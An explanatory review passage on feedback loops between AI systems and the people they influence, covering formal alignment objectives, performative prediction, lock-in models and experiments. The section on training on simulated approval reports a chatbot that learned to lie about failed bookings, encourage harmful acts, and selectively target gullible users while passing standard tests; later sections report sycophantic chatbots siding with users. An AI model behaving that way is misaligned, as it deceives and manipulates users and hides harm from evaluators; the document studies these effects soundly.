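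As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between copies of its environment, so that it wouldn't benefit later from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. They also distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same, which could lead it to shield them from good arguments.

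### Eight notions of alignment

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which answers the question of whose scores count.

| Notion | Who scores each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Influence him, if the horizon is three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to please |
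| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence him, even over one step | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone, unless he starts out influenced | Can lock in the starting self's mistakes |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving those selves, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
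| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how he changes over time | Leave him alone | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone, unless he is already influenced | Allows clickbait and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that someone has declared correct | Depends on the self | Someone must choose the self, and the system may still push him away from it |
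| ParetoUD | Every self he could reach, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward is the closest match to RLHF, because raters judge an answer after reading it. By then, flattery, an authoritative tone or missing information may already have influenced them. Of the eight objectives, final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people.

ParetoUD, the authors' own proposal, combines two tests. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if every self the person could reach expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

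expected total(θ, policy) ≥ expected total(θ, inaction), for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. This avoids comparing the scores of different selves, since each self compares policies only on its own scale. It also allows some influence, as in the case of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI system may encourage either career, though ParetoUD doesn't determine which.

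For Bob and Diana, only inaction passes the test. The test may also get harder to pass as systems become more capable, because when a system can change a person in more ways, more possible selves can veto its actions. It also isn't always clear what counts as inaction. A recommender, for example, has to show something. The clickbait example uses ordinary news as inaction, a choice the paper acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

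All this assumes that the designer knows every θ and how each action changes it, so real designers face a harder problem. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the best policy may have no correct definition when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without such a definition.

### Constructive alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and want to control how it happens.

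They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A woman may want to stay in bed, plan to run a marathon, think of herself as an athlete and value her health. A system that looks only at what she does at six in the morning will mostly learn about her short-term wants.

Their model also separates the person's beliefs, b, from her preferences, θ, and the design of the interaction, m, from the system's action, a. A DR-MDP combines each pair. In a fitness app, the exercise the AI system suggests is an action, while the daily notification and the order of the buttons are part of the design. At the next step, the state of the world and the person's preferences and beliefs all depend on their current values and on a and m.

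Separating a from m helps show who is responsible, because the trained system chooses the action while designers and institutions control the design. If users became obsessed with their step counts, the company could vary the notifications while keeping the suggestions the same, to see which of the two mattered. Separating a from m is harder for a chatbot, because it chooses its own wording and tone.

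The system tries to improve the person's well-being over her whole path through these states, which it can only estimate. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how it may do so. In the table, θₜ and bₜ are her preferences and beliefs at step t, and Σ is the sum over all steps.

| Limit | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The total conflict between her layers of preference must stay within a tolerance; γ, which is at most 1, can give later steps less weight | Σ γᵗ × conflict(θₜ) ≤ ε₁ |
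| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with the path | dissatisfaction(path, final θ) ≤ ε₂ |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences must not stray too far from where they would have gone under a comparison policy | Σ distance(expected θₜ with the system, expected θₜ under comparison) ≤ B |
| Epistemic integrity | The system must not be expected to make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | expected error(bₜ₊₁) ≤ error(bₜ) |
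| Empowerment | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open | None given |

Separating beliefs from preferences distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob breaks the limit on false beliefs, while nudging Diana to exercise need not mislead her about anything. Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because he approves of his conversion once he has been influenced. Like final reward, reflective endorsement relies on the judgment of the final self, so it needs the other limits to keep the system from producing that approval. Inner coherence has a similar gap, since an addict who is happy with his addiction may feel very little conflict.

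Much of what chatbots do to people involves no factual error, such as giving someone a taste for praise. Those cases depend mainly on bounded influence, whose formula doesn't quite match its purpose. Suppose an assistant shifts a woman's concern for privacy by 0.05 on some scale in the first week and then has no further effect. The formula counts the gap between her and the comparison path again every week, so a budget of B = 1 runs out after 20 weeks even though she changed only once. A second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but because it caps the gap at each step, it limits how far she can ever be from that path, however slowly she gets there.

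The formula also compares averages. If a system had an even chance of pushing someone far to the left or equally far to the right, the average shift would be zero and the system would pass. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch, and these faults look fixable. Researchers could measure how fast the gap grows and compare the full range of outcomes instead of the average.

### Measuring the change and setting the limits

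A harder problem is that nobody can observe θ or b directly, so the system has to infer them from what people do and say. If the letter-writer starts choosing more flattering answers, his taste may have changed, his letters may have improved, or he may have been in a hurry. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and may want to ignore others, and that the right remedy depends on why the preferences changed.

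The way people are asked can change their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are the same. A company could therefore seem to meet or break its limits because of how it worded the survey.

The comparison path, which is how the same woman would have turned out without the assistant, also cannot be observed. A randomized trial would show only the average difference between people who were given the assistant and people who were not. That could be enough to regulate a product, but not to protect a user whom it affects much more than most.

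Someone must also choose what to compare the AI system's influence against. Suppose an AI tutor raises a child's interest in mathematics by 6 points and a human tutor would have raised it by 5. The AI system's influence is 6 points compared with no tutor, but only 1 compared with the human tutor. Kanwal and Tran say that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. They also accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful path, as in addiction.

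An assistant can also influence people by keeping them as they are, so its influence shouldn't be measured just against their starting preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which each assistant pulls its user towards a picture of that user's past values. A strong pull can stop users from adapting when circumstances change, but comparing them with their starting preferences would suggest that they hadn't been influenced.

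Finally, someone must set the tolerances. A tolerance of zero would forbid good teaching, and a large enough one would allow propaganda. Kanwal and Tran leave the numbers open and say that choosing them involves value judgements. Their model, like the DR-MDP, does not include the person who makes those judgements. But that person probably uses AI systems too, and may loosen the tolerances because of the influence they were supposed to control.

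## Mathematical conditions under which the loop settles

A two-line model, invented here purely as an illustration, shows how the loop gain affects where people's views end up:

AI's answer = 1.2 × people's current view

people's next view = (1 − k) × 1 + k × AI's answer

Without the AI, people would hold the view 1, which is correct. The AI exaggerates their current view by a fifth, and people form their next view by giving its answer weight k and their unaided view weight 1 − k. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies a change in people's view by 1.2k, the loop gain. If the loop settles, it settles at (1 − k) / (1 − 1.2k), where the next view equals the current one.

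| Weight k | Loop gain | View after one round | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.18 | Never; it grows without limit |

At k = 0.7 the loop is stable but settles at 1.88, far from the true value of 1, and it would climb back there even if someone corrected people's view to exactly 1. After one round the four views lie between 1.06 and 1.18, so an experimenter who stopped there might reasonably conclude that the weight hardly matters.

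### When a model changes its own data

The best-developed theory of such loops is performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced in 2020. It covers any prediction that people react to. For example, a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers take it and it jams. Or a bank's model marks an applicant as risky, so the bank charges her more, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. The developers then retrain the model on the resulting data.

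The theory calls a model stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. The 2020 theorem, which Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate, says that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < α / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: how far the data can move when the model's settings move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to shift the points to turn one set into the other.
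- α measures how sharply the training error curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones. A large α means a steep-sided valley with a clear lowest point.
- β measures how much the slope of the training error can change when a data point moves by one unit.

In one trip round the loop, moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature α, its lowest point then shifts by at most εβ/α. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain, and the theorem requires it to be below 1. For a single predicted number scored by squared error, α and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. For example, retraining converges if raising a forecast by one minute raises the outcome by at most half a minute.

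A stable model need not be the best one. Suppose a bank can use model A or model B, and borrowers respond differently to each.

| Model in use | Errors A makes per 100 loans | Errors B makes per 100 loans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 3 |

If the bank uses model A, A fits the resulting data better than B does, so A is stable. If the bank uses B, A also fits the data better, so the bank switches to A and its errors rise from 3 to 10. After the switch, A still looks like the better model on the bank's data. To discover its mistake, the bank would have to compare what happened under each model, which retraining never does. The 2020 paper proved that stable and best models lie close together under certain conditions. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) points out that they can be far apart in general.

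Zhang and colleagues also give a condition for several companies whose models affect one another's data, as when one bank tightens its rules and the rejected applicants go to its rivals. The loop is guaranteed to settle if the squares of the companies' εβ/α ratios add up to less than 1. A single bank with a ratio of 0.6 meets this condition, but four such banks do not, because the squares of their ratios add up to 1.44.

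The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, although all this assumes that it does. Valdrighi and colleagues construct a case in which every applicant would repay, and nine tenths are of one type and one tenth of another. The model can only favour the rarer type or treat both alike. It treats them alike if it is trained on all applicants. But once it favours the rarer type even slightly, the bank lends only to that type. Those borrowers all repay, and retraining strengthens the preference until it reaches the limit. The bank rejects 90% of the applicants who would repay, but its records contain no defaults. This happens even though the model doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

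To fix this, they put an upper and lower bound on the chance that a rejected applicant would have repaid, and train against the worst case within those bounds. This keeps the retrained models within a limited distance of the stable model, and the limit shrinks as the bank learns more about the people it rejects.

### Stability without limits on how people respond

The 2020 condition rules out sudden jumps, but institutions often cause them. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that graduation rates jump at that cut-off.

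In an extreme version of the school example, no stable model exists. Suppose the school steps in whenever a student's predicted chance of graduating is one half or lower. Every student it helps graduates, and every other student drops out. If the model predicts 0 for everyone, everyone graduates, so retraining on that year's data gives a prediction of 1. The school then helps nobody, everyone drops out, and retraining returns the prediction to 0. The prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is as wrong as possible every year.

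Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by analysing a mixture of models instead of a single one. A learning method's regret is the total error of the models it actually used, minus the total error of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. In a no-regret method, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They prove that if a company picks at random among all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is as close to stable as the average regret is to zero. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, and it also covers several learners at once and populations that respond to the whole history of models. A workaround like this is needed because finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable once εβ/α exceeds 1, even when there are no discontinuities.

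Retraining on all past data, rather than only last year's, is one such method under suitable conditions. In the school, it gives predictions of 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching one half, while whole year groups alternately graduate and drop out. No single prediction would have scored much better on those outcomes, so the mixture of predictions is nearly stable, but half the students get no help and drop out. A fixed prediction of one half would have got everyone help every year, and so would a fixed prediction of 0, even though it would always have been wrong.

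Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result helps explain why common training methods prevent runaway loops. That seems fair for runaway prediction errors, but the result doesn't show whether people end up well off or with true beliefs.

### Signals that the model cannot influence

A different way past the condition on ε is to ask what else, besides the model, affects the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of every outcome does not depend on the model. He calls this part the stable signal. For a video site it might be the quality of a video:

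average watch time = a × quality + b × predicted watch time

The prediction matters because the site promotes videos that it expects people to watch. If b is above 1, ordinary retraining runs away.

Hardt's fix is regularisation, which means adding a penalty for large predictions to the training error. Engineers usually do this so that a model copes better with new data, but here it lowers the loop gain. With a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction, each round gives

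next prediction = (a × quality + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

The gain is now b / (1 + δ). However large b is, a large enough δ brings it below 1.

Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and δ = 4. A good video has quality 3 and a poor one has quality 1, and the site starts with a strong, mistaken bias toward the poor one.

| Retraining round | Prediction for good video | Prediction for poor video |
|---|---|---|
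| Start | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Settled | 1 | 0.33 |

By the third round the site ranks the two videos correctly, even though its influence is twice as strong as that of quality. Without the penalty, the predictions would go from 2 and 6 to 7 and 13, then to 17 and 27, and the poor video would always stay ahead.

The settled predictions are badly wrong, though. The prediction for the good video is 1 minute, but people watch it for 5 (3 plus twice the prediction). Hardt states that retraining recovers only the direction of the signal, meaning the relative sizes of the predictions, which is enough to rank them. The two-line model at the start of this section has only one number, so there is nothing to rank and the theorem does not rule out settling at 1.88.

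The site can work out the scale from two rounds of retraining. The prediction for the good video fell by 0.60 and then by 0.24, so the gain is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4. Multiplying the gain by 1 + δ gives b = 2, and the site can then use the update rule to recover the quality of 3. This works only if the signal and the feedback stay the same between rounds.

If only the ranking matters, the site can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size before each release. Hardt proves that this works for any positive b, unless the site starts from exactly the opposite of the signal. His measure of the remaining error shrinks by a factor of at least b / (a + b) per round. If the split is 90% ranking and 10% quality, that factor is 0.9, and cutting the error to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds, or nearly two years for a company that retrains monthly.

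The guarantee about direction depends on b being the same for every item. Hardt also shows that when b differs between items, retraining can settle on the wrong order. Suppose frank answers have an appeal of 3 independent of the chatbot and no feedback (b = 0), while flattering answers have an independent appeal of 2 and a feedback of b = 3 because people acquire a taste for them. With δ = 4, frankness settles at 3/5 = 0.6 and flattery at 2/(5 − 3) = 1. Retraining still settles geometrically, but it ranks flattery above frankness even though frankness has the greater independent appeal.

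A stable signal may still not be good. Many people liked flattery before chatbots existed, and retraining on their feedback would reinforce flattery as readily as quality.

The same algebra applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text and the latest model wrote the rest, the gap between model and human text shrinks by 10% each round. The gap still shrinks toward zero if the fresh share falls over time, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit, as it does for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to only 1, and about 29% of the original gap never closes.

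Keeping all the old data makes the loop settle much more slowly. If a tenth of each addition is fresh and developers throw nothing away, halving the gap will in the long run take about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

These results require that the fresh text comes from people whom the models haven't changed. If people write more like chatbots every year, even fresh text carries the models' influence.

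### Models of individual people

Performative prediction treats the public as a single body of data. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that designers also need formal interaction models, which represent each user separately. In these models, each user has three parts: an internal state (such as a preference or an attention span), a rule for how the AI's outputs change that state, and a rule for how that state affects the user's behaviour. The AI has the same three parts, with the users' behaviour as its input.

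They give a small example about boredom:

next attention span = 0.5 × current attention span + video quality

watch time = video quality × current attention span

If a site always shows videos of quality 2, attention settles at 4 and watch time at 8. Suppose it switches to cheaper videos of quality 1. Watch time immediately halves to 4, then keeps falling to 2 as attention shrinks to 3, to 2.5 and eventually to 2. A test that lasted for one video would miss a third of the total drop in watch time.

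Dean and colleagues see four uses for such models: describing the interaction precisely enough to simulate it, monitoring it, anticipating its effects on society, and testing ways to control those effects. They found that the literature on recommender systems concentrated on anticipating and controlling, with much less on monitoring. Monitoring matters because the outcome in the boredom example depends on the 0.5, which someone has to measure.

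### False confidence from counting evidence twice

In the two-line model, the AI did harm because it exaggerated. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) shows that an AI can also do harm by accurately repeating what people tell it.

In the model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. At every step, each takes a new measurement, which is noisy but right on average. Each keeps a private estimate, which is the average of their own measurements so far, and a combined estimate, which also includes what others have told them. They share only the combined estimate.

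They weight estimates by precision, which is one divided by the variance. For equally good, independent measurements, precision simply counts them, so 20 measurements are worth 20 times as much as one. The AI discounts each user's claimed precision by a factor λ₁, and each user discounts the AI's by λ₂. A trust of 1 means taking the claim at face value. Users don't talk to one another. At each step:

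user's precision = own evidence + λ₂ × AI's last precision

AI's precision = own evidence + (N − 1) × λ₁ × a user's last precision

Substituting the upper line into the lower one shows what happens to the AI's confidence after a trip through the users and back:

AI's precision two steps later = evidence from measurements + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × AI's precision now

The loop gain for confidence is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If it is below 1, borrowed confidence fades and the combined precision grows linearly with the number of real measurements, so new evidence keeps its influence and all the estimates approach the truth. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows only linearly. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the estimates freeze at values determined by early noise.

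With N = 101, people and AI lock in when the gain, 100 × λ₁λ₂, exceeds 1. This happens whenever both levels of trust, λ₁ and λ₂, are above 0.1, so people and AI can discount each other almost tenfold and still lock in. The gain is 4 if both levels are 0.2, but only 0.25 if both are 0.05, in which case the group learns the truth.

The cause is double counting. Each user treats the AI as an independent source, though the AI learned partly from her. Suppose both levels of trust are 0.2 and, for simplicity, that everyone has made one measurement, nobody makes any more, and users and AI take turns to listen. The AI hears 100 users and claims a precision of 1 + 100 × 0.2 × 1 = 21. Each user hears the AI and claims 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5.2. The AI listens again and claims 105, which is already more than the 101 that all the measurements together provide. After one more exchange it claims 441, even though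 everyone has reported honestly.

The theorem in the paper's main text mistakenly uses the symbol for the private estimate. That estimate is an average of a user's own measurements, so it approaches the truth whatever the AI does. The theorem makes sense only for the combined estimate, which the proof in the appendix uses. The difference matters because users in a locked-in group still have the evidence that would correct them, but give it almost no weight.

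The theorem is also weaker than "lock-in to a false belief" suggests. It establishes that the combined estimate has zero probability of ending exactly on the truth, but not how far off the estimate will be. When a hundred people start with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and the group might freeze quite close to the right answer. A bias that everyone shared at the start would be much worse, but the model excludes this by assumption.

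The outcome also depends on how trust changes with the number of users. The AI gives its users a total weight of (N − 1)λ₁. If that total were fixed at 1 and spread over 100 users, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require the users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

They checked the threshold numerically with 15 runs at each of three gains. At 0.9 the groups approached the truth. At exactly 1.0 the groups still tended towards it but became overconfident, and at 1.1 every run converged to a false value. An extension of the theorem covers trust that changes slowly, as long as the gain stays above 1 by some margin. Under the same equations, the group could recover if trust later fell and the gain stayed below 1, because the borrowed confidence would shrink on every trip around the loop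 while real evidence kept accumulating.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with simulated conversations. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions drawn from r/ChangeMyView, an internet forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority, which saw the group's opinions and passed back a summary view. Each agent then updated its opinion according to a trust level the researchers had assigned. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

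The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Opinions on the Ginsburg question started in two camps but converged to about 0.9 after 200 rounds. On all four topics the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the researchers report that this held across eight runs.

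The loss of variety is believable, since everyone consulted the same source. The extremes are harder to interpret because, under the instructions, agents "must take a unambiguous stance" and must not call the issue complex, which makes a moderate view hard to hold. The instructions also described the authority to agents as an expert, and asked the authority to pick one of the existing opinions instead of averaging them. Some agents still moved to more hedged views, and how often this happened depended on the language model.

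No new evidence entered the simulation, and the topics have no measured right answer, so the simulation can show convergence but not whether the result is false. Qiu and colleagues also looked for a decline in variety in records of real chatbot use and found mixed results.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

Tomašev and colleagues replace the fixed truth with a changing optimum, the set of values that would currently serve a user best. The optimum drifts and sometimes jumps, as when a new technology changes which habits are useful. At each step, four things move a user's values: random exploration, a pull towards the average of her neighbours' values, learning from the environment, and a pull towards her assistant's picture of her values. That picture moves only part of the way towards her current values at each step, so the assistant pulls her towards her past values.

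For a single user and a target that moves at a steady speed, they find that she trails behind it by

lag = (speed of target / learning rate) × (1 + assistant's pull / assistant's update rate)

In the standard settings, the learning rate is 0.05, the assistant's pull and update rate are both 0.1, and the target moves by 0.002 per step. The formula gives a lag of 0.04 without the assistant and 0.08 with it. If the pull rises to 0.5, the lag is 0.24.

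The distance between the user and the assistant's picture of her is the speed of the target divided by the update rate, so it doesn't depend on the pull. It is 0.02 in all these cases. A company that monitored how well its assistants matched their users would measure the same 0.02 even if those users were six times further behind the target than they would have been alone.

In the model, people use the assistant less as the mismatch between it and them grows, but a mismatch of 0.02 hardly affects use. Users never compare the assistant with the world. Sycophancy makes matters worse by hiding the mismatch. At a mismatch of 0.5, a user would rely on the assistant 29% of the time, but this would rise to 78% if flattery hid four fifths of the mismatch's effect.

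The researchers also simulated 1,000 users, each with 60 dimensions of values. After the optimum jumped suddenly, populations recovered more slowly the harder their assistants pulled, and most slowly when a strong pull was combined with a slow update rate. In one 150-step run with a very large jump at step 30, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum and kept using assistants heavily.

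In Tomašev and colleagues' own equations for a single user, what they call value lock-in is only a delay, because the user eventually catches up if the target stops moving. At the standard rates, her distance from the target halves after about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 with an assistant whose pull is 0.1, and 80 with one whose pull is 0.5. With a pull of 0.5, more than a third of the distance would remain at the end of a run like theirs. A delay that long may still be serious, since people can suffer a good deal while their values catch up.

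They also prove that, for a single user and a steadily moving target, a stronger pull always increases the total error. This result follows from their assumption that the assistant can offer only the user's own past. An assistant that detected changes in the world before its user did could pull her forwards.

### Why the models disagree

In Hardt's model, retraining returns to the signal. Users may never reach the truth in Qiu and colleagues' model, and they reach it late in Tomašev and colleagues' model. These differences come mostly from three assumptions.

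| Model | Outside evidence | Awareness of the loop | Contact between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt | Keeps its influence in every round | Not needed if predictions are rescaled | Not represented |
| Qiu and colleagues, theorem | New every round, but can lose its weight | Nobody allows for it | None except through the AI |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | None | Agents think the authority is an expert | None except through the authority |
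| Tomašev and colleagues | A steady pull towards present conditions | Users notice only whether the assistant matches them | Each user drifts towards her neighbours' average |

Outside evidence arrives in every round of both Hardt's model and the lock-in theorem, so its presence alone does not guarantee convergence to the truth. Hardt's rescaling reduces the model's influence to the same size each round, so the outside evidence always keeps some weight. In the lock-in theorem, nothing limits the confidence that users take from the AI. If users always gave a tenth of the weight to their own measurements, whatever precision the AI claimed, and the AI averaged their views, the whole group would converge to the truth. Such rules are crude, but they don't require anyone to know how strong the loop is.

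Awareness would eliminate the double counting if it were complete. A user who knew exactly what the AI had learned from her could subtract it, but she couldn't subtract what it had learned from other users, who had themselves been listening to the AI. That would require records of where each opinion came from, which in practice only the company has.

Contact between people has opposite effects in the two models. In Tomašev and colleagues' simulations, moderate social influence helps people track the optimum when individual exploration is very noisy, because averaging over neighbours cancels some of the noise. In the lock-in model, people add up one another's confidence instead of averaging their views, so talking increases double counting. Suppose each user also gives the other users a total trust of C. The same equations then give lock-in when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ + C exceeds 1. With N = 101 and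 λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.05, the first term is 0.25, so the group does not lock in if its members place no trust in one another. If they trust one another with C = 0.8, the total rises to 1.05 and the group locks in.

The same assumption determines whether an echo is harmful. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant that instantly copied its user's opinion would not shift it, since it would only tell her what she already thought. In the lock-in model, she would take the copy as a second opinion and become more certain. Researchers can test which model is closer to the truth by measuring whether people grow more confident in an opinion when a chatbot repeats it back to them.

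## Laboratory experiments on each half of the loop

The formal models show what happens at a given loop gain, but only experiments with people can measure that gain. Most experimenters study one half of the loop at a time, either how people's judgements affect an AI system trained on them or how an AI system affects its users' judgements.

### How much people change on their own

To show that an AI system changed people's answers, researchers need to know how much those answers vary without it. *Moral Change or Noise?* tested this with a hard moral choice. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, based on eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

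Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people took part in up to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, participants went against their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

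Someone who randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A company that asked them once before they tried its chatbot and once afterwards could easily mistake such a difference for the chatbot's influence.

Wavering also limits what a model can learn. The researchers trained models to predict the participants' choices and measured each participant's steadiness in two ways. They checked whether the person gave the same answer to a repeated pair, and whether a model of the person's choices in one session still fitted the next. One kind of model, trained separately on each person's answers, was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for the 147 who were steady on both. A model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but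 it was less accurate for everybody.

Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict random departures from someone's usual answer. But such departures should make a model equally wrong a day after the training session and a week after it. For the least steady group, the error grew with time since the training session in three of four tests, which suggests that what these people cared about was changing too.

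Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired of comparing kidney patients by the two-hundredth pair. Their choices don't show which, and a model retrained on the latest ones would learn the simpler rule in either case.

No AI advised the participants, so the experiment gives only a baseline for measuring AI influence. The participants also had no medical training and made imaginary decisions. The experiment lasted only days, and moral views may change much more over years.

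### Training on simulated approval

Carroll and colleagues' formal model predicts that training a system on people's approval rewards it for influencing those people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to influence its users in this way. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, had the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated this over several rounds.

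In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when they heard about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel given the weather. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

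The more surprising and important result is that the chatbot learned harmful behavior even when very few users rewarded it. The researchers made 2% of the therapy users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had only these users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give them that encouragement and to give everyone else sound advice. It distinguished the two groups using information about each user's background, even when that information didn't mention gullibility.

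This kind of behaviour is hard to see in averages. If a chatbot gives harmful advice only to the 2% of users who are gullible, a test on 1,000 typical users will include just 20 bad conversations. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse than the original.

The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking setting it mainly replaced lies about the booking with subtler attempts to talk the user out of the trip. Letting the chatbot reason in writing before it answered didn't help, since its reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

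The chatbot learned all this in conversations only one or two turns long. The short horizons that Krueger and others suggested would not have prevented it, because the chatbot is rewarded for influencing the user as soon as the user rates the reply. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, they saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons are worse.

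These results are now dated, since the model was small and its users were language models instructed how to react. The main assumption behind the experiments was that at least a few real people would reward harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about the answers to factual and coding questions. Later experiments tested whether ordinary users prefer a chatbot that takes their side, which is a milder version of the assumption.

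### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with their users. They took 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had decided that they were. Eleven widely used models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. This figure alone doesn't prove flattery, because a model that judged quarrels badly for any other reason would also clear many posters when all of them were in the wrong. But when the researchers gave the models more general requests for advice, the models also endorsed users' actions more often than human advisers did.

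The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a single AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to either treat the participant's behaviour as justified or condemn it.

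Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored with the flattering AI than with the critical one.

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
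| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The effect on repair for real conflicts was less than half the size of the effect for imagined ones, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot can tell them. Participants also reported only their intentions, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

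A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the critical chatbot was not neutral. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the live chats, the gap of about one point was a 25% increase, so the average ratings must have been roughly 4.2 with the critical chatbot and 5.2 with the flattering one. Someone who had talked to neither might have given a rating of 4.2, which would mean the flattery caused the whole gap, or 5.2, which would mean the criticism did.

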